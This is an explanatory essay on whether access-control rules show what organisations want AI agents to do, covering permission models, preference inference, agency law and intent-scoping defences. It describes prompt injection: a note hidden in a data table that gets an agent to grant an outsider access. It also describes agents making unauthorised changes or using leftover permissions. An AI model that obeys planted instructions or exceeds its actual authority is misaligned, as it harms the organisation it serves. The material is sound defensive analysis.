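# Access-control policies as evidence of what people want AI agents to do

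## Access rules and the problem of telling an agent what is wanted

An access-control policy is a set of machine-enforced rules for who may perform which action on which resource in a computer system, such as who may open a patient's file or approve a payment. Most organisations have such rules, usually spread over several systems. They also have audit rules, which set out what staff must record, review or keep separate, and logs of what people did. Organisations created these to protect information from misuse, but AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks by operating other software, might also use them to work out what people want. A short instruction leaves out details that an agent needs, and the access rules look like a detailed account of who does what. How much an agent can learn from them is an open question. A permission could be treated as evidence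 of what the organisation wants, or only as an outer limit that gives no such evidence. A third view is that the only way to find out what people want is to ask them.

### What an instruction leaves out

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, studied 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the opening instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Users added useful requirements as the work went on, and by the researchers' count the agent could have inferred 52% of these from the project. In their running example, a checkout page keeps timing out and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the reply was lost, so an agent that does exactly what the user asked will charge customers twice. The agent could have found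 the missing requirement, one charge per order, in records it could open. The other 48% of the added requirements also matter, because the agent could not have found them by reading.

Current models are poor at this kind of inference. On Liu and colleagues' benchmark of 64 tasks, the success rates of eight leading models fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when the models got a partial instruction instead of the full one. Each partial instruction covered at most two of the five requirements, so the drop is probably smaller for ordinary requests.

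The unstated part of a request is often a boundary. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gives the example of a request to delete old documents to free up space, which any colleague would take to exclude active projects and files with no backup. In another example, someone asks an agent to forward an email thread to a new vendor and expects it to remove the internal remarks about pricing first. The best of 16 models met every unstated requirement in 48.3% of 205 such scenarios. The test set excluded any scenario that all the leading models passed, so this figure is weak evidence of how often agents fail on everyday requests.

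Two other studies identify more specifically which gaps in instructions cause problems. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on underspecified tasks, found that agents comply less well when constraints are unclear and seldom ask about them. It advises users to state in advance what data the agent can use, what it may do with the data and when it must get approval. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which studied instructions for running computer infrastructure, traced most actions on the wrong resource, or on too many resources, to instructions that didn't name the target. Vague verbs did less harm when only one target was possible.

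Which data, which operations, whose approval, which resource: these are more or less the headings under which organisations already write their access rules.

### How organisations write access rules

The simplest form of access rules is a table, which Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, called the access matrix. It has a row for each party that can act and a column for each thing that needs protecting, and each cell lists the actions that party may take on that thing. A single permission in a cell is a grant. In Lampson's example, one party owns a file and can read and write it, while two others can only read it. The owner can add entries to the file's column, so the matrix also records who may change the matrix itself.

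Setting permissions person by person is tedious when staff come and go. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) describes systems that attach permissions to roles instead. In a hospital, the doctor's role includes prescribing drugs, while the pharmacist's role includes dispensing them but not prescribing. A newly hired pharmacist gets all of that role's permissions when assigned to it. According to Ferraiolo and Kuhn, a role's permissions derive from laws, ethics, regulations or accepted practice rather than an administrator's taste. If that is right, a role is some evidence of what the organisation wants.

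Their formal rule claims less than this. Write exec(s, t) for "subject s can carry out transaction t", AR(s) for the role that s is currently using, and TA(r) for the transactions that role r allows. Then

exec(s, t) ⇒ t ∈ TA(AR(s)).

A person can carry out a transaction only if they are using a role that allows it, but having such a role does not guarantee that they can go ahead. Ferraiolo and Kuhn mention a trainee who holds the role of supervisor and still faces extra restrictions.

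Attribute-based rules test properties of the requester, the resource and the circumstances instead of checking a list of names. NIST's *Attribute Based Access Control ABAC*, an overview from the US standards agency, gives the example of a rule that opens heart patients' records to every nurse practitioner in cardiology. Such a rule appeals to administrators because it also covers a nurse who joins next year. But this means it grants some access that nobody considered case by case.

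These schemes usually use default deny, under which the system refuses whatever no rule permits. If everyone forgets to write a rule for a folder, it stays closed. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) because users quickly notice a mistaken refusal, whereas a mistaken permission may go unnoticed in normal use. Anyone inferring intentions from the rules should therefore expect more surplus permissions than missing ones, since the missing ones are more likely to be fixed.

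An empty cell is also ambiguous, since it may be an oversight or a carefully considered decision. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an airline that might withhold from its reservation agents the ability to print passenger lists, so that when the police ask for a list, the right level of management reviews the request. The system records the restriction but not the reason for it, which is in somebody's head or in a memo.

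The same paper gave the standard wording of least privilege, the principle that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The military rule of "need to know" is one instance. Under this principle, an agent assigned to list unpaid invoices could read invoices but not change anything.

Separation of duty stops one person from carrying out a combination of steps that would let them commit fraud. The usual example, which Ferraiolo and Kuhn also use, is initiating a payment and authorising it. A static version bars anyone with the initiator's role from also having the authoriser's role. A dynamic version lets one person hold both roles but not authorise a payment they initiated. To apply the dynamic version, the system needs a record of who did what to each payment, which a table of standing permissions does not contain.

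Audit rules mostly take effect after the act. Saltzer and Schroeder note that some systems record when each file was last used. If the owner sees a tamper-proof record, they may notice a use that should not have happened. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that this could replace prevention, since a clever intruder can erase the traces.

The word "principal" has two meanings in this area. In computer security it is, in Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, the entity to which a system grants authorisations. In writing about agents it commonly means the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. When an agent logs in, it is the principal in the security sense, while its employer is the principal in the other. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, try to bridge the usages with a hierarchy of principals that runs from the human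 user through the deploying organisation and the agent down to the tools. Their central point, which holds whichever terms are used, is that an agent's valid credential does not establish that the right person authorised this action for this task. Here, "principal" means whoever the agent acts for, and "requester" means whoever makes a request to the system.

### Intended, implemented and exercised policy

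"The policy" can mean several different things, and most arguments about what an agent can learn from access rules depend on which one is meant. *Detecting and Resolving Policy Misconfigurations in Access-Control Systems* (Bauer, Garriss and Reiter, 2011), which used logs from an office building's electronic door locks, draws the distinctions most clearly.

Implemented policy is what someone has explicitly configured in the system. Exercised policy is the part of the implemented policy that allowed the accesses in the logs. Intended policy is the implemented policy plus whatever is consistent with the users' intentions but not yet configured. Unexercised policy is the intended policy minus the exercised policy.

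Their example is Bob, a new student supervised by a professor called Alice. The department gives Bob access to his office. Alice would gladly let him into the lab and the machine room too, but neither she nor the department arranges it. The intended policy therefore covers all three rooms, but the implemented policy covers only the office. Once Bob opens his office door, his access to the office has been exercised, while access to the lab and the machine room remains unexercised. He will discover that he lacks permission when he tries to enter the lab and can't.

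On these definitions, exercised ⊆ implemented ⊆ intended. The second inclusion is an assumption. It suits a building where people complain only about locked doors, but it rules out a permission that the system grants and nobody wants. To allow for that case, intended policy has to mean the access that the responsible people would approve if asked, whatever the current settings are. Access that is implemented but not intended is an over-grant, and access that is intended but not implemented, like Bob's to the lab, is an under-grant.

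Bauer and colleagues measured intention much as "if asked" suggests, by giving each person in charge of a door a list of users and asking which of them they would be willing to give access to. They also warn that intended policy is rarely complete at the outset and often takes shape in response to new situations. For some permissions, the organisation may not have an intention until somebody asks.

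### What gets lost between a rule and its enforcement

Bauer's distinctions compare sets of permissions. *We Have Met the Enemy and He Is Us* (Bishop, Engle and colleagues, 2008) uses a different scheme, devised by Carlson, which follows a single rule from what people mean to what a machine does. In the paper's example, Yasmin may read medical records to treat patients. If she reads them to sell the contents to an insurance company, she breaks the rule. Anyone else who reads them through her account also breaks it.

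| Level | What it covers | Yasmin's case |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Person, resource, action and circumstances, including purpose | Yasmin may read medical records in order to treat patients |
| Feasible | Account, resource and action, as far as a system can express them | The account "yasmin" may read medical records |
| Configured | The settings chosen on a particular system | The account "yasmin" has read access to the folder that holds the records |
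| Actual | Whatever is possible on the running system, flaws included | Anyone who exploits a flaw in the software may reach the records too |

Most of the meaning is lost between the ideal policy and the level directly below it. The ideal policy is a set of quadruples (s, o, a, e) of subject, object, action and environment, where the environment includes intent. Every lower level is a set of triples (s, o, a). An ordinary computer can check which account is requesting what, but not who is at the keyboard or why they want the record, so the lower levels leave out both conditions.

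Further mismatches arise at lower levels, leaving people with too little access or too much. In a later version, Bishop, Engle and colleagues (2010), in *A Risk Management Approach to the “Insider Threat”*, imagine Mary, who compiles health statistics and whose account can read files with a certain ending in a certain directory. If a colleague saves patient data anywhere else, Mary can't read it, although she should be able to. They also imagine Nancy, who leaves her company on a day when the system administrator is ill. Nobody disables her account, so she still has access after she leaves.

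An agent that tries to learn what people want from the access rules has to climb this ladder, and even the lowest rungs take work. Bishop and Peisert's *Your Security Policy is What??* proposed deriving a site's policy from its configuration files. It describes an auditor who checks that no machine accepts a forbidden type of remote login. She finds none that does, but misses the line in many configuration files that will switch the service on at the next restart. With enough care, one can recover the configured policy from the configuration, but not its purpose, because the configuration never contained it. Unlike a file server, a language model can reason about a purpose, but it still has to get the purpose from another source.

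The two vocabularies correspond only roughly. Implemented policy is the configured level. Intended policy, as Bauer and colleagues measured it, is below the ideal level, since their questionnaire asked who may go through which door but not for what purpose. An organisation could remove every over-grant and under-grant and still have rules that don't specify purpose.

### A payments office

A small invented office shows what this means for an agent. Ana, Ben and Cai are clerks, who view and enter invoices. The managers, Dee and Eli, view invoices, approve payments and change suppliers' bank details. Fay is the auditor and needs to view invoices and read the audit log. Ben was given permission to change bank details for a one-off job, and nobody withdrew it afterwards. Fay approved payments in her previous role and still has permission to do so.

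| | Invoices | Payments | Suppliers' bank details | Audit log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (clerk) | view, enter | – | – | – |
| Ben (clerk) | view, enter | – | change | – |
| Cai (clerk) | view, enter | – | – | – |
| Dee (manager) | view | approve | change | – |
| Eli (manager) | view | approve | change | – |
| Fay (auditor) | view | approve | – | read |

Two of the 16 grants in the matrix are over-grants, but nothing in the table sets them apart. The entry that lets Ben change bank details looks just like the ones that let Dee and Eli do so. The logs may not help much either. Both permissions count as exercised because Ben used his during the one-off job and Fay used hers in her old post, and only the dates would show that the use had stopped.

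Now the office sets up an agent with Ben's permissions and tells it to "clear the overdue invoices". "Clear" could mean paying them, entering the ones missing from the system so that a manager can approve them, or finding out why they are stuck. Under the matrix, the agent cannot approve payments, so if clearing means paying, someone else has to approve them. If the agent searches the matrix for people who can approve, it will find Dee, Eli and Fay. If it picks Fay, the auditor, she will be approving payments that she may later have to audit.

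Suppose that several invoices are overdue because payments to one supplier keep bouncing, and the supplier's latest invoice shows a new account number. The agent can remove the obstacle by changing the bank details, but sending a forged invoice with a new account number is also a common way of stealing from a payments office. Bishop and colleagues adopted a definition in 2010 under which an insider attack takes place whenever someone uses a right that exists at a lower level of policy but not at a higher one, whatever their motive. An agent that updated the account number in good faith, using a permission that the office never meant Ben to keep, would be carrying out an insider attack under this definition.

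Ana and Cai have the same job as Ben but lack his extra permission, which hints that it may be unintended. But the table would look the same for an office that had put one clerk in charge of supplier records. The intended grants are also open to doubt. Dee can change a supplier's account number and then approve a payment to it, and the table doesn't show whether the office accepts this or relies on a dynamic separation-of-duty rule held elsewhere.

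So the agent can conclude that it may not approve payments, and that at some point somebody allowed Ben's account to change bank details. Whether it can also conclude that the office wants those details changed when an overdue invoice seems to require it depends on what a permission is evidence of.

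## The case for reading permissions as evidence of what an organisation wants

One answer is that a permission is evidence of what the organisation wants, because somebody took the trouble to create it. This argument comes from outside computer security. People keep adjusting the place where they live or work until it suits them, so a newcomer can learn a good deal about their preferences by looking around. For example, a guest who sees a row of shoes by the front door will usually take theirs off without asking. People also arrange access rules to suit themselves, so an agent could read them in the same way.

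### How to infer preferences from a room

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into an algorithm. The paper concerns reinforcement learning, in which a machine chooses actions to maximise a number called the reward. Whoever defines the reward has to include everything that matters, and people tend to forget the things that should stay as they are. In the paper's main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door, and a vase stands on the shortest path. She doesn't mention the vase, so a robot that follows only her instruction will break it.

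But the vase is still intact after Alice has been using the room for some time. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, explain informally that if Alice didn't care about the vase, she would probably have broken it at some point, and if she wanted it broken, she would certainly have done so. The intact vase is evidence of what she wants because keeping it intact takes some care, and under most possible preferences she would have no reason to take that care. Dust on the vase is no evidence that she likes dust, because dust collects regardless of what she wants.

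The algorithm starts from a guess about what Alice values. Each state s of the room has a list of features f(s), such as the number of broken vases and whether she is standing on a carpet. A parameter θ gives each feature a weight, and the reward is the weighted sum:

r(s; θ) = θᵀf(s).

In the model, Alice acted in the room for T steps before the robot arrived, and she was roughly rational. In state s, she takes action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a; θ)), where Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward she can expect from taking that action. She therefore picks almost at random between actions that are about equally good, and nearly always avoids one that is much worse.

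The robot knows how the room works, so for any θ it can calculate how probable a given history would be. It doesn't know what Alice actually did, only the state s₀ in which it found the room. It therefore adds up the probabilities of all the histories h that end in that state:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(h | θ), summed over every h that ends in s₀.

Finally, it searches for the θ that maximises this sum. At each step, it computes the change in θ that would make each history more likely, averages these changes with more weight on the more probable histories, and adjusts θ accordingly.

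Some invented numbers show how strong the inference can be. Suppose a person who doesn't care about the vase has a one in four chance of breaking it each time they cross the room. The vase would survive ten crossings with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.06. A careful person would almost never break it, so an intact vase after ten crossings favours the hypothesis that Alice is careful by about 18 to 1. After a single crossing, the ratio is only 4 to 3. If her route never goes near the vase, its survival is no evidence of whether she cares about it.

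### What the method recovered

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in five small grid worlds, which they designed to show its strengths and limits.

| Environment | What the robot found | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | An intact vase near Alice's path | Walked around the vase |
| Toy train | An intact vase and a moving train | Avoided both |
| Apples | Two apples in a basket, and no instruction | Picked more apples |
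| Batteries | One of two batteries gone, and a running train | Put the other battery in the train |
| Far-away vase | An intact vase far from Alice's path | Broke the vase |

For comparison, Shah and colleagues also ran two methods that discourage a robot from changing things. One penalised any departure from the room's original features, and it broke the toy train immediately because a broken train stays in the same place. The other penalised changes that made some states unreachable, and it spared the train. Neither method picked apples, or delivered the battery when the instruction didn't mention the train. Both spared the far-away vase, but Shah and colleagues' own algorithm broke it. Alice would have had no occasion to break that vase, so its condition wasn't evidence of her wishes. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it also considered routes that passed the vase, and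 then left the vase alone.

The results also depended on how long the robot assumed Alice had been there. It learned little when it assumed too short a time. When it assumed too long a time, it still worked out what to leave alone, but it became worse at finding tasks to do, because collecting only two apples in 100 steps would suggest that Alice had little interest in apples.

These tests gave the robot a lot of help, including complete knowledge of how each world worked and a hand-written list of relevant features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to simulated robots with continuous movement. Its system used models trained to run backwards from the observed state and sample plausible histories, instead of adding up every possible one. From one snapshot of a two-legged "cheetah" balancing on its front leg, including the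 speeds of its joints, the system learned to balance fairly well, though it sometimes fell over. With ten snapshots of the cheetah running forwards, it earned about half the score of the controller that had produced them. A simpler method that only rewarded resemblance to the snapshots did better at running backwards but failed to reproduce the balancing. All the snapshots came from a controller that was already good at the task, so the assumption of competent effort was true by design.

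*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) placed the state of the world in the same mathematical framework as other evidence about preferences, such as a person switching a robot off. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applied that framework to six kinds of feedback, but not to the state of the world. Neither paper tried anything like a permission table.

### From rooms to permission tables

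In some ways, access rules are better evidence than a room. A robot in Alice's room needs a list of the features that might matter, whereas a permission table already names the person, the action and the resource. The history of the rules may also be available. For *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (2009), Bauer, Cranor and colleagues interviewed 13 people who managed access to files or rooms in five organisations. Most of those who configured the systems kept some record of who had requested each change, typically an email. An agent that could read such records could look up why Ben, the clerk in the payments office, got permission to change suppliers' bank details, instead of guessing.

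Access rules also take effort to maintain. One administrator in these interviews gave each user a private directory and each project a shared one, and resisted requests for anything else because exceptions were a nuisance to manage. Two others checked the access list for every door in their department once or twice a year and sent in corrections. If an exception exists despite such resistance, somebody probably wanted it enough to argue for it, at least at the time. In *Baaz*, Das, Bhagwan and Naldurg automated the search for mistakes in permissions, which depends on the assumption that most permissions reflect what people intend.

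The parallel is most useful because access rules record worries that people leave out of their instructions. A manager who tells an agent to clear the overdue invoices is unlikely to add that whoever enters an invoice must not also approve the payment. The rule is already in force, so nobody thinks about it, just as Alice didn't think about the vase. Shah argues in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* that the state of the world is especially good evidence about what should not change, which is also what people tend to forget to specify.

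People draw this kind of inference from physical barriers. Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2023) studied objects that people use to signal "keep away" by making access take slightly more effort, such as a rope across an entrance. Anyone can step over the rope, but they understand that somebody put it there for a reason. According to *Inferring the social meaning of objects with intuitive physics*, people can do this with unfamiliar objects too, by thinking about how much effort it takes to get past them. An explicit rule that denies access is much like the rope, but an empty cell in a default-deny system is less like it because nobody had to put it there.

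### Where the parallel breaks down

The biggest difference between a vase and a permission is what happens when nobody cares about them. A neglected vase in a busy room will probably get broken, but a neglected permission stays in place, so its presence doesn't show that anyone still wants it. Bauer, Cranor and colleagues cite the bank Société Générale, which reported a trading loss of $7.2 billion in 2008. An employee had moved from monitoring trades to making them, and the bank had not removed his old access rights, which were good evidence of what it had wanted him to do in his previous job.

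The algorithm also assumes that one person shaped the room. Of the 13 interviewees, 11 worked with at least one colleague who could make the same kinds of change. The people who decided who should have access often couldn't see the settings, and those who managed the settings often didn't know what the others wanted. Six interviewees described staff changes that nobody had told them about. Lindner and colleagues expect environments shaped by many people to require new algorithms.

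Alice is also assumed to know what she wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes this assumption for people who are still discovering their preferences, but its method requires observations of their actions over time, so a single copy of the permission table wouldn't be enough.

An agent reading permissions also has no ready equivalent of the robot's knowledge of how the room works. It may not be able to tell which entries somebody chose and which came from a role, a default setting or a copied account. If a role gives 40 clerks the same permission, the 40 grants reflect one decision and should count as one piece of evidence. The table also omits some decisions. One administrator in the interviews refused to enter any exceptions, so the security guards kept their own list of people they could let into particular rooms.

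Permissions still have some value as evidence, but how much depends on how often unwanted permissions remain in place and how often wanted ones are missing.

### How much a grant should change an agent's mind

The standard way to weigh such evidence is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. To take hypothetical figures, suppose that before looking at the permissions, an agent thinks the organisation wants a certain action with probability 0.10. The probability that the organisation would grant permission is 0.95 if it wants the action and 0.20 if it doesn't.

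| | Grant | No grant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted actions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Unwanted actions | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| All actions | 275 | 725 | 1,000 |

Out of 1,000 such actions, 275 have a grant, and 95 of those are wanted. Finding a grant raises the probability that an action is wanted from 0.10 to 95/275, or about 0.35. Only 5 of the 725 actions without a grant are wanted, so a missing grant lowers the probability to about 0.007. A grant multiplies the odds that an action is wanted by 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, and a missing grant divides them by 0.80/0.05 = 16.

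In this example, a missing grant is stronger evidence than a grant. People usually notice a mistaken refusal and get it fixed, so wanted actions rarely lack a grant. But one in five unwanted actions has a grant, and there are nine times as many unwanted actions as wanted ones. Most grants are therefore for unwanted actions, even though the system refuses most unwanted actions.

More under-grants would make a missing grant weaker evidence. If a share u of wanted actions lack a grant and a share 0.20 of unwanted actions have one, a grant multiplies the odds that an action is wanted by (1 − u)/0.20, and a missing grant divides them by 0.80/u. At u = 0.20, the two are equally strong, and each changes the odds by a factor of four. Between 0.20 and 0.80, a grant is the stronger evidence. At u = 0.30, a grant raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.28, while a missing grant lowers it to 0.04. At u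 = 0.80, wanted and unwanted actions would be equally likely to have a grant, so the table would give no evidence of which actions are wanted.

There is a little evidence on the value of u. *A user study of policy creation in a flexible access-control system* (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2008) compared the access that people wanted to give others with the access they set up using keys and a phone-based system. *Smart Phones*, a set of course slides about the study (Khasymski, 2009), lists 13 wrongful refusals among 244 rules for the phone-based system, or about 5%. But u would be higher if some of the 244 rules were refusals that the owners wanted. The same technology could also have many gaps early on. In the door-lock logs that Bauer and colleagues published in 2011, people had to correct the policy at the moment of access 212 times, in a system with only 29 users and 25 doors. In 21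 of these cases, the person waited more than an hour.

The prior matters as much as the error rates. If Ben's and Fay's are the only over-grants in the payments office, 14 of the 16 grants are intended, so an agent that guesses "intended" for any grant will be right 88% of the time. For Dee, a manager, that 88% is the probability that she should be able to approve payments. Her permission is not evidence that the office wants her to approve a particular payment today, because she would have it whether or not the office wanted that, which makes the likelihood ratio 1.

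The age of an account also matters. If the office set up the agent's account last week, people have had little time to notice missing permissions. A gap in the agent's permissions is then weaker evidence of what the office wants than a gap in those of Ana, who has been a clerk there long enough to complain about permissions she lacks.

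## The case that permissions set limits and say nothing of purpose

On the second view, every permission is like Dee's standing permission to approve payments. It establishes whether an action is allowed, but not whether anyone wants it done now. An agent should therefore get its purpose from its task and check its permissions only to find out whether it may go ahead.

### Permission, obligation and desire

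Deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, usually starts from obligation and defines permission in terms of it, as *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (2024) explains. Write Oa for "a ought to be done" and Pa for "a may be done". Then

Pa ≡ ¬O¬a.

Someone may do an act a if they have no obligation to refrain from it. The standard system also assumes that obligations never contradict each other, so anyone who ought to do something may do it (Oa → Pa). But permission doesn't imply obligation. Often someone may do an act and may also not do it (Pa and P¬a). For example, Dee may approve a payment and may also leave it alone, and knowing this doesn't help her choose.

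The rule that obligation implies permission is more useful in its contrapositive form. If ¬Pa, then ¬Oa, so something a clerk may not do cannot be the clerk's duty. This is one reason a missing grant can be better evidence than a grant. The inference is safe only for the intended policy, because the implemented policy may lack permissions that people meant to grant.

Wanting something is different from permitting or requiring it. An employer can permit staff to resign while hoping none of them will. A manager can want a payment to go out today even though the rules require a second approval that nobody has given.

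### Which kind of permission a grant expresses

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright at first treated permission as the absence of a prohibition. He rejected this view in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action* (1963), because people keep inventing new things to do, and a lawmaker may not have considered them yet. An act is weakly permitted if nothing forbids it, and strongly permitted if the authority's norms also cover it, which roughly means that the authority considered the act and decided to allow it.

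*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) interprets this distinction in terms of preferences. In its example, a set of rules explicitly permits both having cats and not having them, but does not mention bobcats. The strong permission for cats means that having them and not having them are equally preferred, while the absence of any rule about bobcats means that no preference is given. So even when permission is interpreted in terms of preference, neither kind of permission favours doing the act.

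In computer systems, whether a permission is weak or strong depends on the default. Lecture slides from the Autonomous University of Barcelona contrast open policies, whose rules list what the system refuses, with closed policies, whose rules list what it allows. Under an open policy, much of the access has only weak permission, because no rule forbids it. Default deny is a closed policy, so every grant has the form of a strong permission. Each grant is an explicit exception to a general ban, and *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) gives such exceptions as one use of strong permission.

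That doesn't mean somebody considered each case. Von Wright accepted that a strong permission can follow from other norms without the authority knowing it. The rule that opens heart patients' records to every nurse practitioner in cardiology works this way.

Von Wright also distinguished degrees of strong permission. In the weakest, toleration, the authority doesn't care whether the person does the act and won't interfere. A right adds a ban on interference by other people, and a claim adds a duty on them to make the act possible. Even a claim puts no pressure on its holder to act.

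He noticed a problem with the rule that whatever is not permitted is forbidden. If no norm permits either doing something or refraining from it, the rule forbids both, and no one can obey it. One of his repairs was to forbid only the doing, which leaves people free to refrain. Default deny works like the repaired rule, since it can refuse a request but cannot require anyone to make one. An agent with Ben's permissions could do nothing all year and still comply with the payments office's matrix while overdue invoices piled up, so the matrix does not describe what the office wants done.

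### Power and authority in agency law

The law has a similar distinction for people who act on behalf of others. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), an influential statement of US common law, an agent acts with actual authority if, at the time, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal wants the agent to act that way.

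Apparent authority is an agent's power to affect the principal's legal position. It exists when a third party reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that the agent has authority. An agent can therefore commit the principal to a deal the principal never wanted, and so breach the duty to stay within actual authority. Ben's permission is closer to this kind of power, because the accounts system will accept new bank details from him whatever the office wants. AuthorizationBench, a test of AI agents, likewise has a rule that ability is not authority.

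Actual authority can also end without anyone revoking it. Under the Restatement, it ends once circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. By that standard, Ben's authority to change bank details ended with the one-off job, although the permission is still in the system.

An agent's authority extends beyond the principal's exact words to whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand them. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) gives the example that someone who has to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf. It also describes a 2018 case in which a tax and estate planning lawyer signed an arbitration agreement that was part of a hospital admission form. The court held that the lawyer had no authority to sign the agreement, despite having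 the form and being able to sign it.

Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, compare actual authority to the specification of an AI system. In their example, a principal asks an agent to send a document by overnight mail for up to $100. The agent can choose the courier, but if it spends $150, it may have to pay the extra $50. Software cannot be made to pay, so the threat of liability doesn't work on it. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), Desai and Riedl therefore treat agency law as a specification of goals to meet and harms to avoid, and look for technical ways to satisfy that specification.

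Under agency law, a permission can be evidence of what a principal wants, because a reasonable agent interprets its instructions in light of the circumstances it knows about, which can include its permissions. If Dee gives an agent access to supplier records this morning and then asks it to sort out some bounced payments, the new access is part of what she has communicated. The same isn't true of Ben's old permission, because nobody granted it with this task in mind.

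### Valid access for the wrong purpose

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court considered whether it is a federal crime to use valid access to a computer system for a forbidden purpose. According to the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*, Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a law enforcement database that his department allowed officers to use only for police work. A court convicted him of exceeding his authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and an appeals court upheld the conviction.

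The Supreme Court reversed the lower court's decision by six votes to three. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Court held that people who may obtain information for some purposes do not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by obtaining it for others. To violate it, they have to enter a part of the system that is closed to them. The statute covers information that a person is not entitled "so" to obtain, and the majority took "so" to refer to the access the person had. Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* quotes Justice Barrett calling the test "a gates-up-or-down inquiry". The Federalist Society lists further reasons for the ruling, including that Congress had removed a reference to purpose from the statute and that the government's reading would criminalise much everyday computer use.

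Justice Thomas's dissent relied on ordinary property law. Courthouse News reports his example of a valet, who may take a customer's car to park it but not for a joyride. On this reasoning, an employee allowed to use a company computer for one purpose has no authority to use it for another.

The ruling is only about criminal liability. Van Buren's search still broke his department's policy on either reading. The majority treated authorisation as a matter of who can reach which information, while the dissent also considered the purpose of the access. Neither opinion supports an agent that treats every permission as approval to act. An open gate is no evidence of purpose under the majority's test. The dissent ties each permission to a purpose, but access tables seldom record one, although privacy policies sometimes do. The ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*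 notes that the Court did not decide whether a gate has to be a technical barrier.

### Binding an agent to a declared task

If permissions don't contain the purpose, a designer can add it separately. Several recent systems do this by having someone declare a task scope (the actions and resources that one assignment covers) and blocking everything else.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes a system in which the person who starts a session declares its intent, Ψ. This lists the resources and types of action that the task needs, and can also name resources that are off limits. Software outside the language model enforces it, and the agent cannot alter it. Let R_S and A_S be the resources and action types that the agent's existing permissions cover, and let R_Ψ and A_Ψ be those in the declared intent. At the start of the session, the system checks that R_Ψ ⊆ R_S and A_Ψ ⊆ A_S. The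 "intent refinement" proposition then holds for every action a:

Admit_Ψ(a) ⇒ Admit_S(a).

The permissions admit every action that the intent admits, because the action's resource is in R_Ψ and therefore in R_S, and its type is in A_Ψ and therefore in A_S. The converse fails because the permissions can cover resources or action types that the intent leaves out. Declaring an intent can therefore only narrow the set of actions open to an agent.

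Muruaga's system also bans certain pairs of actions within a session, such as reading confidential files and sending external email. A declared intent that explicitly includes both types of action can lift the ban on that pair. The proposition is about single actions, so it doesn't rule out this exception.

Muruaga tested the system on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, by inserting a malicious action after the agent's first legitimate one. Intent checks reduced the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of manipulation, such as adding false calendar events, from 90.5% to 12.1%. Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 used the same type of action as the real task, so the declared intent allowed them. In separate runs, the whole system reduced the share of legitimate user tasks completed by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 when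 a simulated person could approve the actions that needed approval.

Databricks, a data software company, has a similar feature in its open-source agent software, Omnigent. Sinha and Zaharia demonstrate it in *Permission isn't purpose* with an agent that checks the quality of a data table and posts a summary. The agent also has permission to give people access to tables, which it needs for other jobs. An attacker hid a note in the table asking the agent to give an outside "auditor" access. The agent complied when it had no declared intent. When it had one, the system let it read the table, asked a person before letting it post the summary, and blocked the grant of access. The agent can draft the intent, but a person has to approve it. This is one demonstration by the company that makes the product, and it gives no error rates. Sinha and Zaharia note that the check controls which actions run,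 but not what information passes through them.

*Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether declaring intent prevents honest mistakes. In the design, a strong model plans the work but has no tools. For each step, it writes a "contract" that states the goal, quotes the user and sets a scope. Code checks that the quotation is genuine. A smaller, trusted model then decides how much of the step the user authorised and carries out that part.

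For comparison, the same small model reviewed commands that the planner had written. A "blind" reviewer received only the user's words, the command and a record of earlier calls. Another also received the planner's stated goal and the quotation. Wang and colleagues tested each set-up on 96 requests, many of them ambiguous, to cancel jobs, restart services or clean up storage. Many runs stalled because the requests used a term that appeared nowhere in the system, so the researchers repeated the test and explained the term.

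| Set-up | Original: completed safely | Original: unauthorised change | Term explained: completed safely | Term explained: unauthorised change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 9 | 15 | 21 | 14 |
| Blind reviewer | 10 | 10 | 32 | 25 |
| Reviewer who saw the intent | 7 | 2 | 19 | 18 |
| Contracts | 12 | 10 | 35 | 29 |

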